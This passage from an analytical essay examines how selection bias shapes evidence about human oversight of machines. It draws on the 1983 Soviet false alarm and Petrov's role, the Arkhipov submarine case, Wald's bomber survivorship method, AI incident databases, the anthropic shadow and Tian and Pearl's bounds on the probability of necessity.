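The Soviet authorities did not announce the alarm, and it remained secret until Russian journalists tracked Petrov down in the mid-1990s, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. Forden, Podvig and Postol published an early technical account, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), more than sixteen years after the event. They worked out from the positions of the satellite, the sun and the American missile fields that reflections from high clouds had probably caused the alarm.

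The written record from that night is thin. A commission of senior officers disciplined Petrov for failing to keep notes in the logbook. 71 Republic's opinion piece *Stanislav Petrov* (2019) reports his defence that he had a phone and an intercom in his hands and couldn't write. The story therefore depended heavily on a living witness who was willing to tell it. Once the secrecy lifts, an officer who recognised a false alarm has much more reason to talk than one who reported a false alarm as a real attack and whose superior then cancelled the report. Even a diligent journalist who interviewed retired officers would probably hear about more correct judgements than mistakes.

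Secrecy does not always make a story less informative, because when most rescues stay hidden, hearing about one suggests that there were many. Suppose that each rescue in the 1,000 shifts has only a 1% chance of becoming public, purely by luck. The chance that at least one becomes public is then 39% if oversight works well and 9.5% if it works badly, a ratio of about 4.1.

This assumes that a rescue is equally likely to become public under both hypotheses, which may be false. *Broman's Socks and the Nature of Scientific Reporting* (2014) describes a statistician called Karl who reported on Twitter that the first 11 socks he took from his laundry were all different. Another statistician used this to estimate how many socks he owned. But Karl tweeted only because he found his socks remarkable and, probably, because nobody he followed had recently made a similar observation. Once people have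 read one such story, the next has to be more striking to get published.

Rescues may work the same way, since editors lose interest in common events. If 2% of rescues become public when there are about 50, and 10% when there are about 10, people hear of one on average either way. Hearing of at least one is then about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

### Investigators and advocates

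The Hudson landing and the Tempe crash became public at once, and both left a detailed official record because something had gone badly wrong. If the safety operator in Tempe had looked up and braked in time, no comparable investigation would have followed. Pilots' routine corrections of an autopilot seldom leave a public record either.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that one researcher could identify 24 sources of risk in the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian because regulators had published their findings. Most incidents involving AI have no such reports, so outsiders know them mainly through the news. The best-documented cases are therefore mostly accidents, even if people successfully correct machines far more often.

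People who retell the cases then select among them again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, includes its story *The Man Who Saved the World* in a collection called *Heroes and Hiccups*. The collection also includes stories about Boris Yeltsin reaching for the nuclear briefcase and the false missile alert in Hawaii. A false alarm that a duty officer dismissed in a minute and then forgot would not fit such a collection.

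Chatham House, a think tank in London, says it chose to study the 1983 alarm, the Able Archer exercise and the 1995 scare over a Norwegian rocket launch partly to compare the effects of different security environments. But all three come from the known cases of near nuclear use, so they can't show how often officers judge a warning correctly.

The three Cold War episodes in the Brookings essay all ended in restraint that looks wise in hindsight. None is a case in which the same human behaviour had the opposite result, such as an officer dismissing a warning that was true. An advocate can mislead people by selecting cases this way, without inventing or distorting anything.

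### An incident database as a sample

AI incident databases hold thousands of cases, but even a large collection can be unrepresentative because of how its cases were selected. Bostrom (2013), in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning*, gives the example of the 1936 American presidential election. The *Literary Digest* used a very large survey to predict a comfortable Republican victory, but Franklin Roosevelt, the Democrat, won in a landslide.

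The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which covers alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it. Volunteers supply most of the reports, and 123 named contributors account for 84% of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors happened to read about an incident and sent in the article. In the version that Richards and colleagues studied, most submitters had sent in one report and a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database.

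The 1983 alarm is in the database as Incident 27, "Nuclear False Alarm". Besides the opinion piece from 71 Republic, the reports on it include:

- an encyclopedia article, Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003)
- an anniversary story, the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013)
- an obituary, The Guardian's *Soviet officer who averted cold war nuclear disaster dies aged 77* (2017).

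All of these appeared after Petrov became known. A similar alarm that no journalist discovered could not have entered the database this way.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so an incident with a 90% chance at each has a 53% chance of getting in, while one with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance, about 34 times lower.

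A fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The harm is real, but no individual has the money to sue and no journalist reports it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking AI companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of incidents in the AIAAIC database came from the United States and only 5.9% from China. Americans may use more AI in risky ways, but the difference could also reflect where the database's contributors get their news.

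Slow harms are also scarce in incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that students and employees often hide their unauthorised use of AI.

These biases can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. These effects push the number of reported incidents in opposite directions, so a rise or fall in that number may be weak evidence about whether AI is becoming safer.

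The problem is especially serious for claims about human oversight. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to label 1,339 AIID incidents, looking for cases in which people had relied on AI without checking it adequately. These cases rose in number as AI spread and made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

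This is good evidence that unchecked reliance often contributes to reported failures, but it doesn't show how often people fail to check. When a doctor notices that a program's diagnosis is wrong and rejects it, there is usually no harm, no article and no entry in the database. Overseers could catch 99% of a system's errors and still appear in the database only for the 1% they missed.

New laws will do little to fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few leading developers and cover only events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents. These rules produce records of failures,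 but mostly leave out the errors that overseers catch in time.

### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on their outcomes. A researcher might collect every alarm that a warning system raised over ten years and record how the officer on duty handled each one. If there are too many alarms to study, following a stated rule, such as taking the first alarm of every month, would still prevent the researcher from hand-picking cases.

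Researchers could also choose the cases before anyone knows how they will end. For example, a hospital could decide to study the next 200 scans on which a doctor and a program disagree. This follows the spirit of Epstein's proposal, because the researchers define what they will count before they see the results.

Even a small sample can be useful if its cases are chosen beforehand. In the control-room example, observing exactly one rescue in ten shifts chosen this way has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. A far more dramatic rescue found by searching 1,000 shifts would have a ratio of about 1, unless its details were more likely under one of the hypotheses.

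Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which events to count and over what period. For the 1983 alarm, the question might be how many of the false missile alarms from Soviet satellites were reported by duty officers as real attacks each year. Answering it would require the files on the ordinary alarms as well as the famous one.

One objection is that this standard would discard nearly all historical evidence. Nobody selected the Cuban missile crisis for study in advance, and no government is likely to publish the complete records of its warning systems. If only properly sampled cases counted, historians could say almost nothing about how people behave in a nuclear crisis.

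But a biased sample can still be useful if we allow for the bias. Astronomers often do this, because distant objects must be brighter for telescopes to detect them. KIPAC's *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects*, teaching notes from an astrophysics institute, advises students to ask whether the missing objects matter for their question. If they do, students should model how the objects came to be missing and average over whatever remains uncertain.

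The same method works for a rescue. Suppose we hear of one but don't know whether the storyteller searched 10 shifts or 1,000, and we consider the two equally likely. The chance of at least one rescue is then 70% if oversight works well and 55% if it works badly, a ratio of about 1.3. Someone who began at even odds should move to a 56% probability that oversight works well, compared with 83% if the rescue had come from a randomly chosen shift.

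Selection also doesn't weaken a claim that something has happened at least once, and investigators can still establish what happened within a case. A famous case loses little weight if something similar had only a few chances to happen, as the ratio of 4.2 for ten shifts shows.

Databases can also provide a minimum, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm they record as a lower bound on the total. The researchers recommend giving no estimate at all when the plausible figures differ by more than a factor of 100.

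Correcting for this selection requires some idea of which cases are missing. A historian can make a rough guess at how many false alarms remain unreported in Soviet archives, but it is much harder to account for disasters that would have left no one to study them.

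## Survivors, near misses and what they show

Survivorship is the selection effect in which we can observe only what survived, or hear only from survivors. The usual illustration is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which advised the American military during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers saw that returning bombers had many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. Wald told them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there had not come back.

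In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and describe no confrontation with the officers. But W. Allen Wallis, a member of the same group, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. He also recalled that Wald assumed hits were spread evenly over all the planes, so finding few holes in one part of the returning planes suggested that hits there were dangerous. The reasoning in the legend is therefore Wald's, even if the scene is partly invented.

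Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980) reprints the memoranda, which date from around 1943. In one hypothetical example, 400 bombers attack and 359 return. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire caused every loss and that a plane has the same probability, *q*, of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken.

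He then imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane came home. The 68 planes that really returned with one hit would become 68/*q* planes, the 29 with two hits would become 29/*q*², and so on. Since 160 of the 400 planes took at least one hit,

68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

To find the weak spots, Wald compared where the holes were with where they would have been if hits were spread evenly over the plane. The engines made up 27% of the exposed area but had only 19% of the holes, 39 out of 202. The chance of surviving a hit anywhere on the plane was 0.85, so the chance of surviving an engine hit was 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 61%. The fuselage had twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit there brought down only 5% of planes, compared with 39% for the engines.

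If every hole on the returning planes is in one area, perhaps no shots land anywhere else, or perhaps every shot that lands elsewhere is fatal. Wald proved that the holes alone cannot show which explanation is right. He also needed to know how many planes had set out, and he needed a separate estimate of where shots land, which could come from the spread of the enemy's guns or from a firing test. With both pieces of information, he could correct for the missing planes, whereas people who invoke survivorship often only point out that some cases are missing. For officers who judge missile alarms, the equivalent would be how many false alarms occurred and how many of them officers passed on as real attacks.

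Wald also compared two hypothetical missions. The first lost 5% of its planes and the second lost 20%, but a plane's chance of surviving each hit was about the same, 85% in the first and 87% in the second. The second mission lost more planes because the enemy hit far more of them. Wald noted that a plane's chance of being hit has nothing to do with its chance of surviving a hit.

### Fragile or resilient?

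A near miss is an event said to have come close to disaster. As with hits on a bomber, we need to know both how often near misses happen and how likely each was to end in disaster.

Suppose a country has had twelve near misses and no disaster. If each had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all twelve was 0.9¹², or 28%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 0.99¹², or 89%. The record favours the 1% figure by about 3 to 1, so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be 76% sure of the lower one. This is evidence of resilience, but the same record also shows that something went wrong twelve times.

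The table combines the two effects for someone who initially thought the 10% and 1% readings equally likely. The last column assumes the next period has the same length and number of near misses.

| Near misses so far, none of them a disaster | Estimated chance that a near miss ends in disaster | Chance of at least one disaster in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 12 | 3.2% | 26% |
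| 50 | 1.1% | 40% |

A historian who knew of two near misses and then found ten more in the archives should think each one less dangerous than before, but should worry more about the future. This holds only if the new cases are as serious as the old ones. Adding minor faults, such as burnt-out warning lights, to the list does not change the risk.

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described the same ambiguity in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), a paper on how organisations learn from rare events. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline can conclude that its flights are dangerous or that its pilots can handle danger. A sample of "fewer than one" is an event that has not happened, such as a first reactor meltdown. March and his colleagues observed that organisations cope by studying their few events in great detail and by treating near misses and imagined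 accidents as extra experience. They also warned that members of an organisation can agree on a wrong interpretation.

Engineers use near misses more systematically in probabilistic risk analysis, which breaks an accident into a chain of steps and estimates the chance of each. Suppose a hypothetical warning system raises one serious false alarm a year. One in ten gets past the duty officer, one in ten of those gets past the commanders, and one in ten of those leads to a launch. On average, there would be one launch every thousand years. Forty years of records would probably contain no launches, but they would contain about four alarms that got past the officer, enough to estimate roughly how often that happens.

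The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman applies this method to nuclear deterrence. He cautions that a reactor's cooling pump has either failed or not, whereas crises come in every degree of severity. He compares a severe crisis to a coin that teeters on its edge before it falls. If one coin has always landed flat on heads and another has teetered several times before landing on heads, their results are the same, but the second gives more reason to worry.

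Multiplying the chances of the steps in the chain is valid only if each figure allows for what has already gone wrong, a limit the pump example doesn't show. In a tense week the officer and the commanders may both expect an attack, so an alarm that convinces the officer is more likely to convince the commanders too. If half the alarms that got past the officer also got past the commanders, the chance of a launch would be five times as high.

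### Luck or caution

Since 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war. Lewis, Williams and colleagues argue in the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) that the world has been lucky. They used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to study 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, and concluded that inadvertent nuclear use had been more likely than was widely believed. They write that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

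Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, came to the opposite conclusion in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), which reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always acted prudently and that none of the incidents came as close to nuclear war as people often suppose. He thinks caution explains the record better than luck does.

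Both sides give human judgment much of the credit, but they disagree about whether most people in the same position would have judged as well. Petrov's case already raised that doubt. A list of incidents that ended well cannot settle the question, and it does not show which safeguards would have remained if someone had judged badly.

The count of 49 episodes in Tertrais's review does not quite rule out, on its own, a risk that most people would find intolerable. If each episode had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them without it was 61%. If each had a 6% chance, the chance of getting through was still 5%. His evidence about what happened during each episode is stronger. If records show that leaders never seriously considered a launch, the chance of nuclear use in that episode was far below 6%.

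Lewis and colleagues' choice of cases raises a different problem. They were interested in incidents where misjudgment or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, and in how prudent judgment helped prevent it. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 mainly because deliberate strategic hedging seemed to have driven it. Like other collections of known close calls, theirs can show how judgment prevents a war but not how often it does so.

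Their list also supports human oversight of machines less than its use in that debate suggests, because in most of the cases people created the danger that other people defused. Only three of the 13 incidents began with a fault or mix-up in a warning system: the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet one of 1983. In a fourth, in 1995, Russia mistook a real research rocket for a possible attack. The other nine came from causes such as escalating conflicts, miscommunication, espionage and an attempted coup.

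Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their list may include only a small share of incidents. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, while Britain and the United States look worse partly because they have released more information. As the table above shows, finding more incidents would give each side some support, because it would suggest that danger arises more often but that each incident is less likely to end in war.

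Later work has not settled the dispute. Chatham House (2022) returned to the subject and noted much debate over what counts as a near miss and whether some famous cases were close at all. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that scholars tend to treat nuclear crises as one group of events with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is. Some hold that the fear of nuclear weapons restrains leaders in every crisis. If crises work in several different ways, the calculation with 49 episodes was wrong to combine them into a single rate.

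The two sides also start from different views of deterrence. In Nonfiction.fr's *The past and future of nuclear deterrence*, Tertrais credits nuclear weapons with helping to preserve peace. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the 2014 report, challenges the assumption that these weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. His *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) uses French records of the Cuban missile crisis to study why people become overconfident that they can control such crises. A government that believes skill brought it through the last crisis may take greater risks in the next one.

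### The anthropic shadow

Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that a "survivability bias" keeps nuclear scholars from taking catastrophic possibilities seriously. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had raised a general version of this worry in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural threats to humanity. They concluded that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will underestimate them, because no one can find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing.

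In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability *P*, and observers survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe (*P*), and observers have a 10% chance of surviving one (*Q*). Catastrophes strike 500 planets, and observers survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their records. Observers who took that 9% for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as catastrophes become deadlier. If nobody could survive one, no planet with observers would have a catastrophe in its records, however high the risk had been.

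Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that it should make us more pessimistic. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of risk the way survivorship biases other estimates. His central point is that survival is evidence of safety, because it is more likely when the risk is low.

We can see the disagreement by adding a second group of 1,000 planets, where a catastrophe has only a 10% chance of happening. The chance of surviving one is again 10%.

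| | Clean record | Survived a catastrophe | No observers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous group | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Safer group | 900 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose our planet has a clean record and we don't know which group it belongs to. If we take our survival for granted and compare only planets with observers, 91% of the dangerous group and 99% of the safer group have clean records. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If we instead treat our survival as something that might not have happened, we compare 900 safer planets with 500 dangerous ones, a ratio of 1.8 in favour of safety.

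The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the critics. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed the other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Taking survival for granted would mean ignoring that evidence. Kotzen described a similar mistake, treating a result as a background fact.

The critics seem right that survival is evidence of low risk, but it may be weak evidence. The chance of eighty years without a nuclear war was 92% if the yearly risk was 0.1%, and 45% if it was 1%. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1, and a yearly risk of 1% would mean a better than even chance of war over the next eighty years.

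The dispute matters most for events that could leave no observers at all. Nuclear war is an intermediate case. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, but most of humanity would still be alive to record it. If the observers in the example had a 50% chance of surviving instead of 10%, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1.5 instead of 5.5. The effect almost disappears for air crashes, because even if the pilots die, investigators recover the wreckage and the lost flight stays in the statistics.

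### Vasili Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

Witnesses who survive a near miss can still disagree about what happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. The political officer agreed, but the launch also needed the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and he refused. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on arms control, credits both Arkhipov and Petrov with averting disaster and attributes their restraint to a sense of "human connectedness".

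The story depends heavily on the account of Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board. Orlov recalled that the captain furiously ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. But in one published version of his account, the captain then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. In that version, Arkhipov helped calm the captain rather than overruling him alone. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain had come so close to firing.

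Arkhipov's own account, given at a conference in Moscow in 1997, places the danger at a different moment, after the submarine had surfaced, and does not depend on a vote among three officers. An American aircraft flew low over the submarine, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and opened fire nearby. Arkhipov said that a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived, and that once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had really been aiming at them.

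The accounts agree that American forces harassed a nuclear-armed submarine and that its officers might have mistaken this for war. This is good evidence that the situation was dangerous, but the evidence that Arkhipov's refusal prevented a launch is much weaker. Suppose someone is 50% confident in requiring a second officer's consent, and would become 75% confident if they knew the refusal was genuine but stay at 50% if they knew it wasn't. If they give the story an even chance of being true, their confidence should rise to 62.5%.

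Even the popular version is weak evidence about human oversight of machines, because it describes an officer restraining another person, a frightened captain who proposed to fire the torpedo. The case supports requiring more than one person's consent, but it also supports limiting what people on the spot can do. A coded lock like those the United States began fitting to some of its nuclear weapons in the 1960s could have stopped the captain from using the torpedo without Moscow's permission, whoever else was on board.

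## Did the officer's decision in 1983 prevent a nuclear war?

The story of the 1983 alarm also rests largely on the memory of one man, Stanislav Petrov, who described the night to several journalists. The most detailed reconstruction, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), draws on an interview with him. In all the accounts the alarm was false and Petrov judged it correctly, but they differ on what he told his superiors. Specialists also disagree about what would have happened if he had told them something else.

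### The night of 26 September

Petrov usually worked on the warning system's software. According to *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), he was standing in for a friend as duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the secret centre near Moscow that received data from the early-warning satellites. The satellite system, Oko, had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

Shortly after midnight, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was watching the American missile fields from almost 32,000 kilometres up. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but at this angle high clouds could reflect it straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like missile exhaust. The computer reported one launch, then four more, probably because other clouds also reflected sunlight into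 the sensors.

A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". Petrov told Libak that he immediately phoned the duty officer at the warning system's headquarters, who had automatically received the same alarm, and stammered that it was insane. The duty officer replied that he could see it too, and told Petrov to take it easy and do his job.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They also searched the satellite image for the bright, lengthening trail that a real missile would have made, and saw none. Petrov then phoned headquarters again and reported a false alarm. Libak writes that Petrov had eight to ten minutes to decide. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), puts his decision less than five minutes after the alarm began.

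Besides the small number of missiles, he gave other reasons over the years. He did not think the Americans would start a war that would destroy their own country. The system was new and had known flaws. He also told the BBC that the alert looked suspiciously strong, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer rated its reliability as "highest". But he was never sure, and later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50.

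Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) gives another of the officer's reasons, that ground radars showed no attack. But the radars could detect warheads only during roughly the last 15 minutes of a flight that took half an hour or more. Ten minutes after a launch, they would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real, so the lack of a detection was almost no evidence against an attack.

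### What he told his superiors

Many retellings leave out the phone calls. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) reports that Petrov didn't send the computer's warning to his superiors, and Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) says he decided not to notify them. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action". The BBC article begins by saying that he decided not to report the missiles, but some paragraphs later it describes him calling army headquarters to report a malfunction.

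Petrov declined to confirm an attack, but at least the next headquarters already had the alarm. This differs from the common version, in which peace was kept because the people who could order a launch never heard of the alarm. Chatham House treats it as slightly uncertain whether the alarm went further without Petrov. The most recent specialist study, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), concludes that it apparently went automatically all the way to the General Staff, the top of the military command, and that Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain.

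Petrov's oversight consisted of giving an assessment, which the officers above him could accept or ignore. The alarm went up the chain of command by default, so his silence would not have held it back, and he was not "in the loop" in the sense of a person whose approval the process needs. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that he could neither approve a launch nor prevent one.

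### Why war might not have followed anyway

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear weapons and one of Forden's co-authors, is the best-known critic of the idea that Petrov saved the world. In a 2022 essay for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he argued that people who believe this are assuming a policy of *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. The United States prepared to do this, and people tend to suppose that the Soviet Union did too.

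Podvig's 2025 paper describes a different system. In the late 1960s, a high-level Soviet commission rejected launch on warning in favour of a *deep second strike*, which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began moving towards *launch under attack*, which meant retaliating while enemy warheads were still landing. Under either policy, the leaders expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating.

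A false alarm would have had to pass through several stages to cause a launch:

1. The satellite centre sent its alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, which assessed it.
2. The alarm and the assessment went to the command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and from there to the General Staff.
3. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call, which probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
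4. If they agreed, they could send a *preliminary command*. In peacetime, the missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connected them.
5. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions.
6. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide not to.

On this account, the worst likely result of a mistake by Petrov was a preliminary command. The wait for explosions was a particularly strong safeguard because a false alarm involves no warheads. Nothing would have exploded half an hour later, no matter how many officers believed the satellites. For the alarm to cause a nuclear launch, the leaders would have had to abandon their own procedure or mistake something else for a nuclear explosion.

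Earlier false alarms give this argument some support. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during an official's visit, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles would have landed. In March 1979, the system processed an American missile trajectory meant only for calibration as if it were real. Neither incident started the procedure for retaliation.

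The same posture would have limited the damage if Petrov had dismissed a real attack. The leaders would have lost some minutes of preparation, but their plan already assumed they would lose many of their missiles before firing any.

### Reasons for doubt

By contrast, Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, wrote in *MAD FICTION* (2014) that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. He argued that the policy of absorbing an attack before retaliating was largely a fiction on both sides. A few warheads could have killed the leaders or cut them off from their forces, so both governments leaned towards striking first in a crisis. If he was right, frightened Soviet leaders might not have waited for explosions before launching.

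Podvig's account of the procedure is more convincing than Blair's. It draws on the work of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who wrote about nuclear command, and on an interview with a participant in Soviet weapons policy. Blair makes his claim about Soviet launch on warning in one unsourced sentence, in a review of a book mainly about American weapons. But Podvig concedes that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning, so leaders who had prepared to wait could have changed their minds.

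Soviet leaders had reasons to be afraid in the autumn of 1983. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, had earlier run the KGB, the security service, and made detecting preparations for a nuclear attack its main objective. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use NATO exercises that autumn as cover for a first strike. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

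Podvig says there is virtually no documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents, so he too relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. One of these histories dates the alarm to July 1983, perhaps by mistake. Petrov's own accounts also vary. In Libak's article, the light on Petrov's map flashed at a base on the American east coast, although Montana is in the north-west. Petrov told Libak that it was hard to know whether other officers would have acted differently, but nine years later he told the BBC that they would have raised the alarm.

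Podvig's 2022 essay appears to contradict itself about what would have happened next. He writes that somebody would certainly have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, but also that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed it. In his 2025 paper, he says only that recognition was likely. The essay's two claims could both hold if Podvig is confident that the alarm would not have led directly to a launch, but less sure what else it might have led to. For example, it might have led to a preliminary command, which would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. That would not have started a war by itself, but it would have removed one protection at a tense time.

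### The probability of necessity

The dispute is about what statisticians call the *probability of necessity*, the chance that the good outcome would not have occurred without the person's intervention, given that both occurred. Nobody can observe this probability directly, because each occasion happens only once, either with the intervention or without it. But the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) that rates from many occasions can set limits on it.

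Let *S*₁ be the share of occasions that end safely with a human overseer, and *S*₀ the share that end safely without one. The probability of necessity is then

at least (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / *S*₁, and at most (1 − *S*₀) / *S*₁,

except that it can never be below 0 or above 1.

If outcomes are safe 99% of the time with a human and 97% of the time without, then 1,000 occasions with a human would include 990 safe outcomes and 10 disasters. Without the human, 30 of the same occasions would have ended in disaster. If all 10 actual disasters would have happened anyway, the human prevented the other 20. If the human caused all 10, the human prevented 30 different ones. The human was therefore necessary in at least 20 of the 990 safe outcomes (0.02/0.99, or 2.0%) and at most 30 (0.03/0.99, or 3.0%).

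The limits assume that occasions with and without a human are alike in everything else that affects safety. If a government put officers only where it had the best sensors, some of the extra safety would come from the sensors, but the formula would count that as the officers' effect. Tian and Pearl also derived limits for cases where this assumption fails, but these require experimental results as well as ordinary records. Adding the assumption that the human never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened reduces the range to its lower end, here 2.0%.

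A low probability of necessity can lead people to undervalue oversight. In the example, at least 97% of the safe outcomes would have been safe anyway, so someone who credits the human with one of them is nearly always wrong. Yet having a human reduces the number of disasters from 30 to 10, and prevents at least 20 of the 30 that would have happened without one.

The 2% to 3% is an average over all occasions, most of them uneventful, so it is not an estimate for Petrov, who faced a serious false alarm. The right comparison would be between serious false alarms that the duty officer rejected and similar ones that he confirmed, but nobody has enough cases of either to calculate a rate. The only way to assess the risk on a single night is to work out how the alarm could have led to war and estimate the chance of each step.

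### Multiplying along the chain

Whether Petrov's decision prevented a war depends first on what he would have done instead. If he had said nothing, headquarters would probably have asked him for an assessment, since it already had the alarm. Confirming the attack would have been more dangerous. Compared with that alternative, the probability that his report of a false alarm was needed to prevent war is the probability that a confirmation would have led to war.

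We can estimate this with the kind of chain that Hellman uses for nuclear deterrence. RAND, an American research organisation, studies accidental nuclear war in a similar way, with diagrams called fault trees. Here is a simple chain for 1983 with invented numbers. Suppose each of the three command centres above Petrov would wrongly accept a confirmed alarm one time in five. The leaders would then send a preliminary command half the time, since it was not a launch order. Having sent it, they would launch without waiting for explosions one time in a hundred. The chance of war is

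0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

But the three centres' mistakes were probably not independent, since all three had the same satellite alarm and the same fear of an American attack. Suppose a shared cause misleads all three one time in ten, and the rest of the time each errs independently one time in nine. Each centre still errs one time in five overall, but the chance that all three err rises from 0.8% to about 10%.

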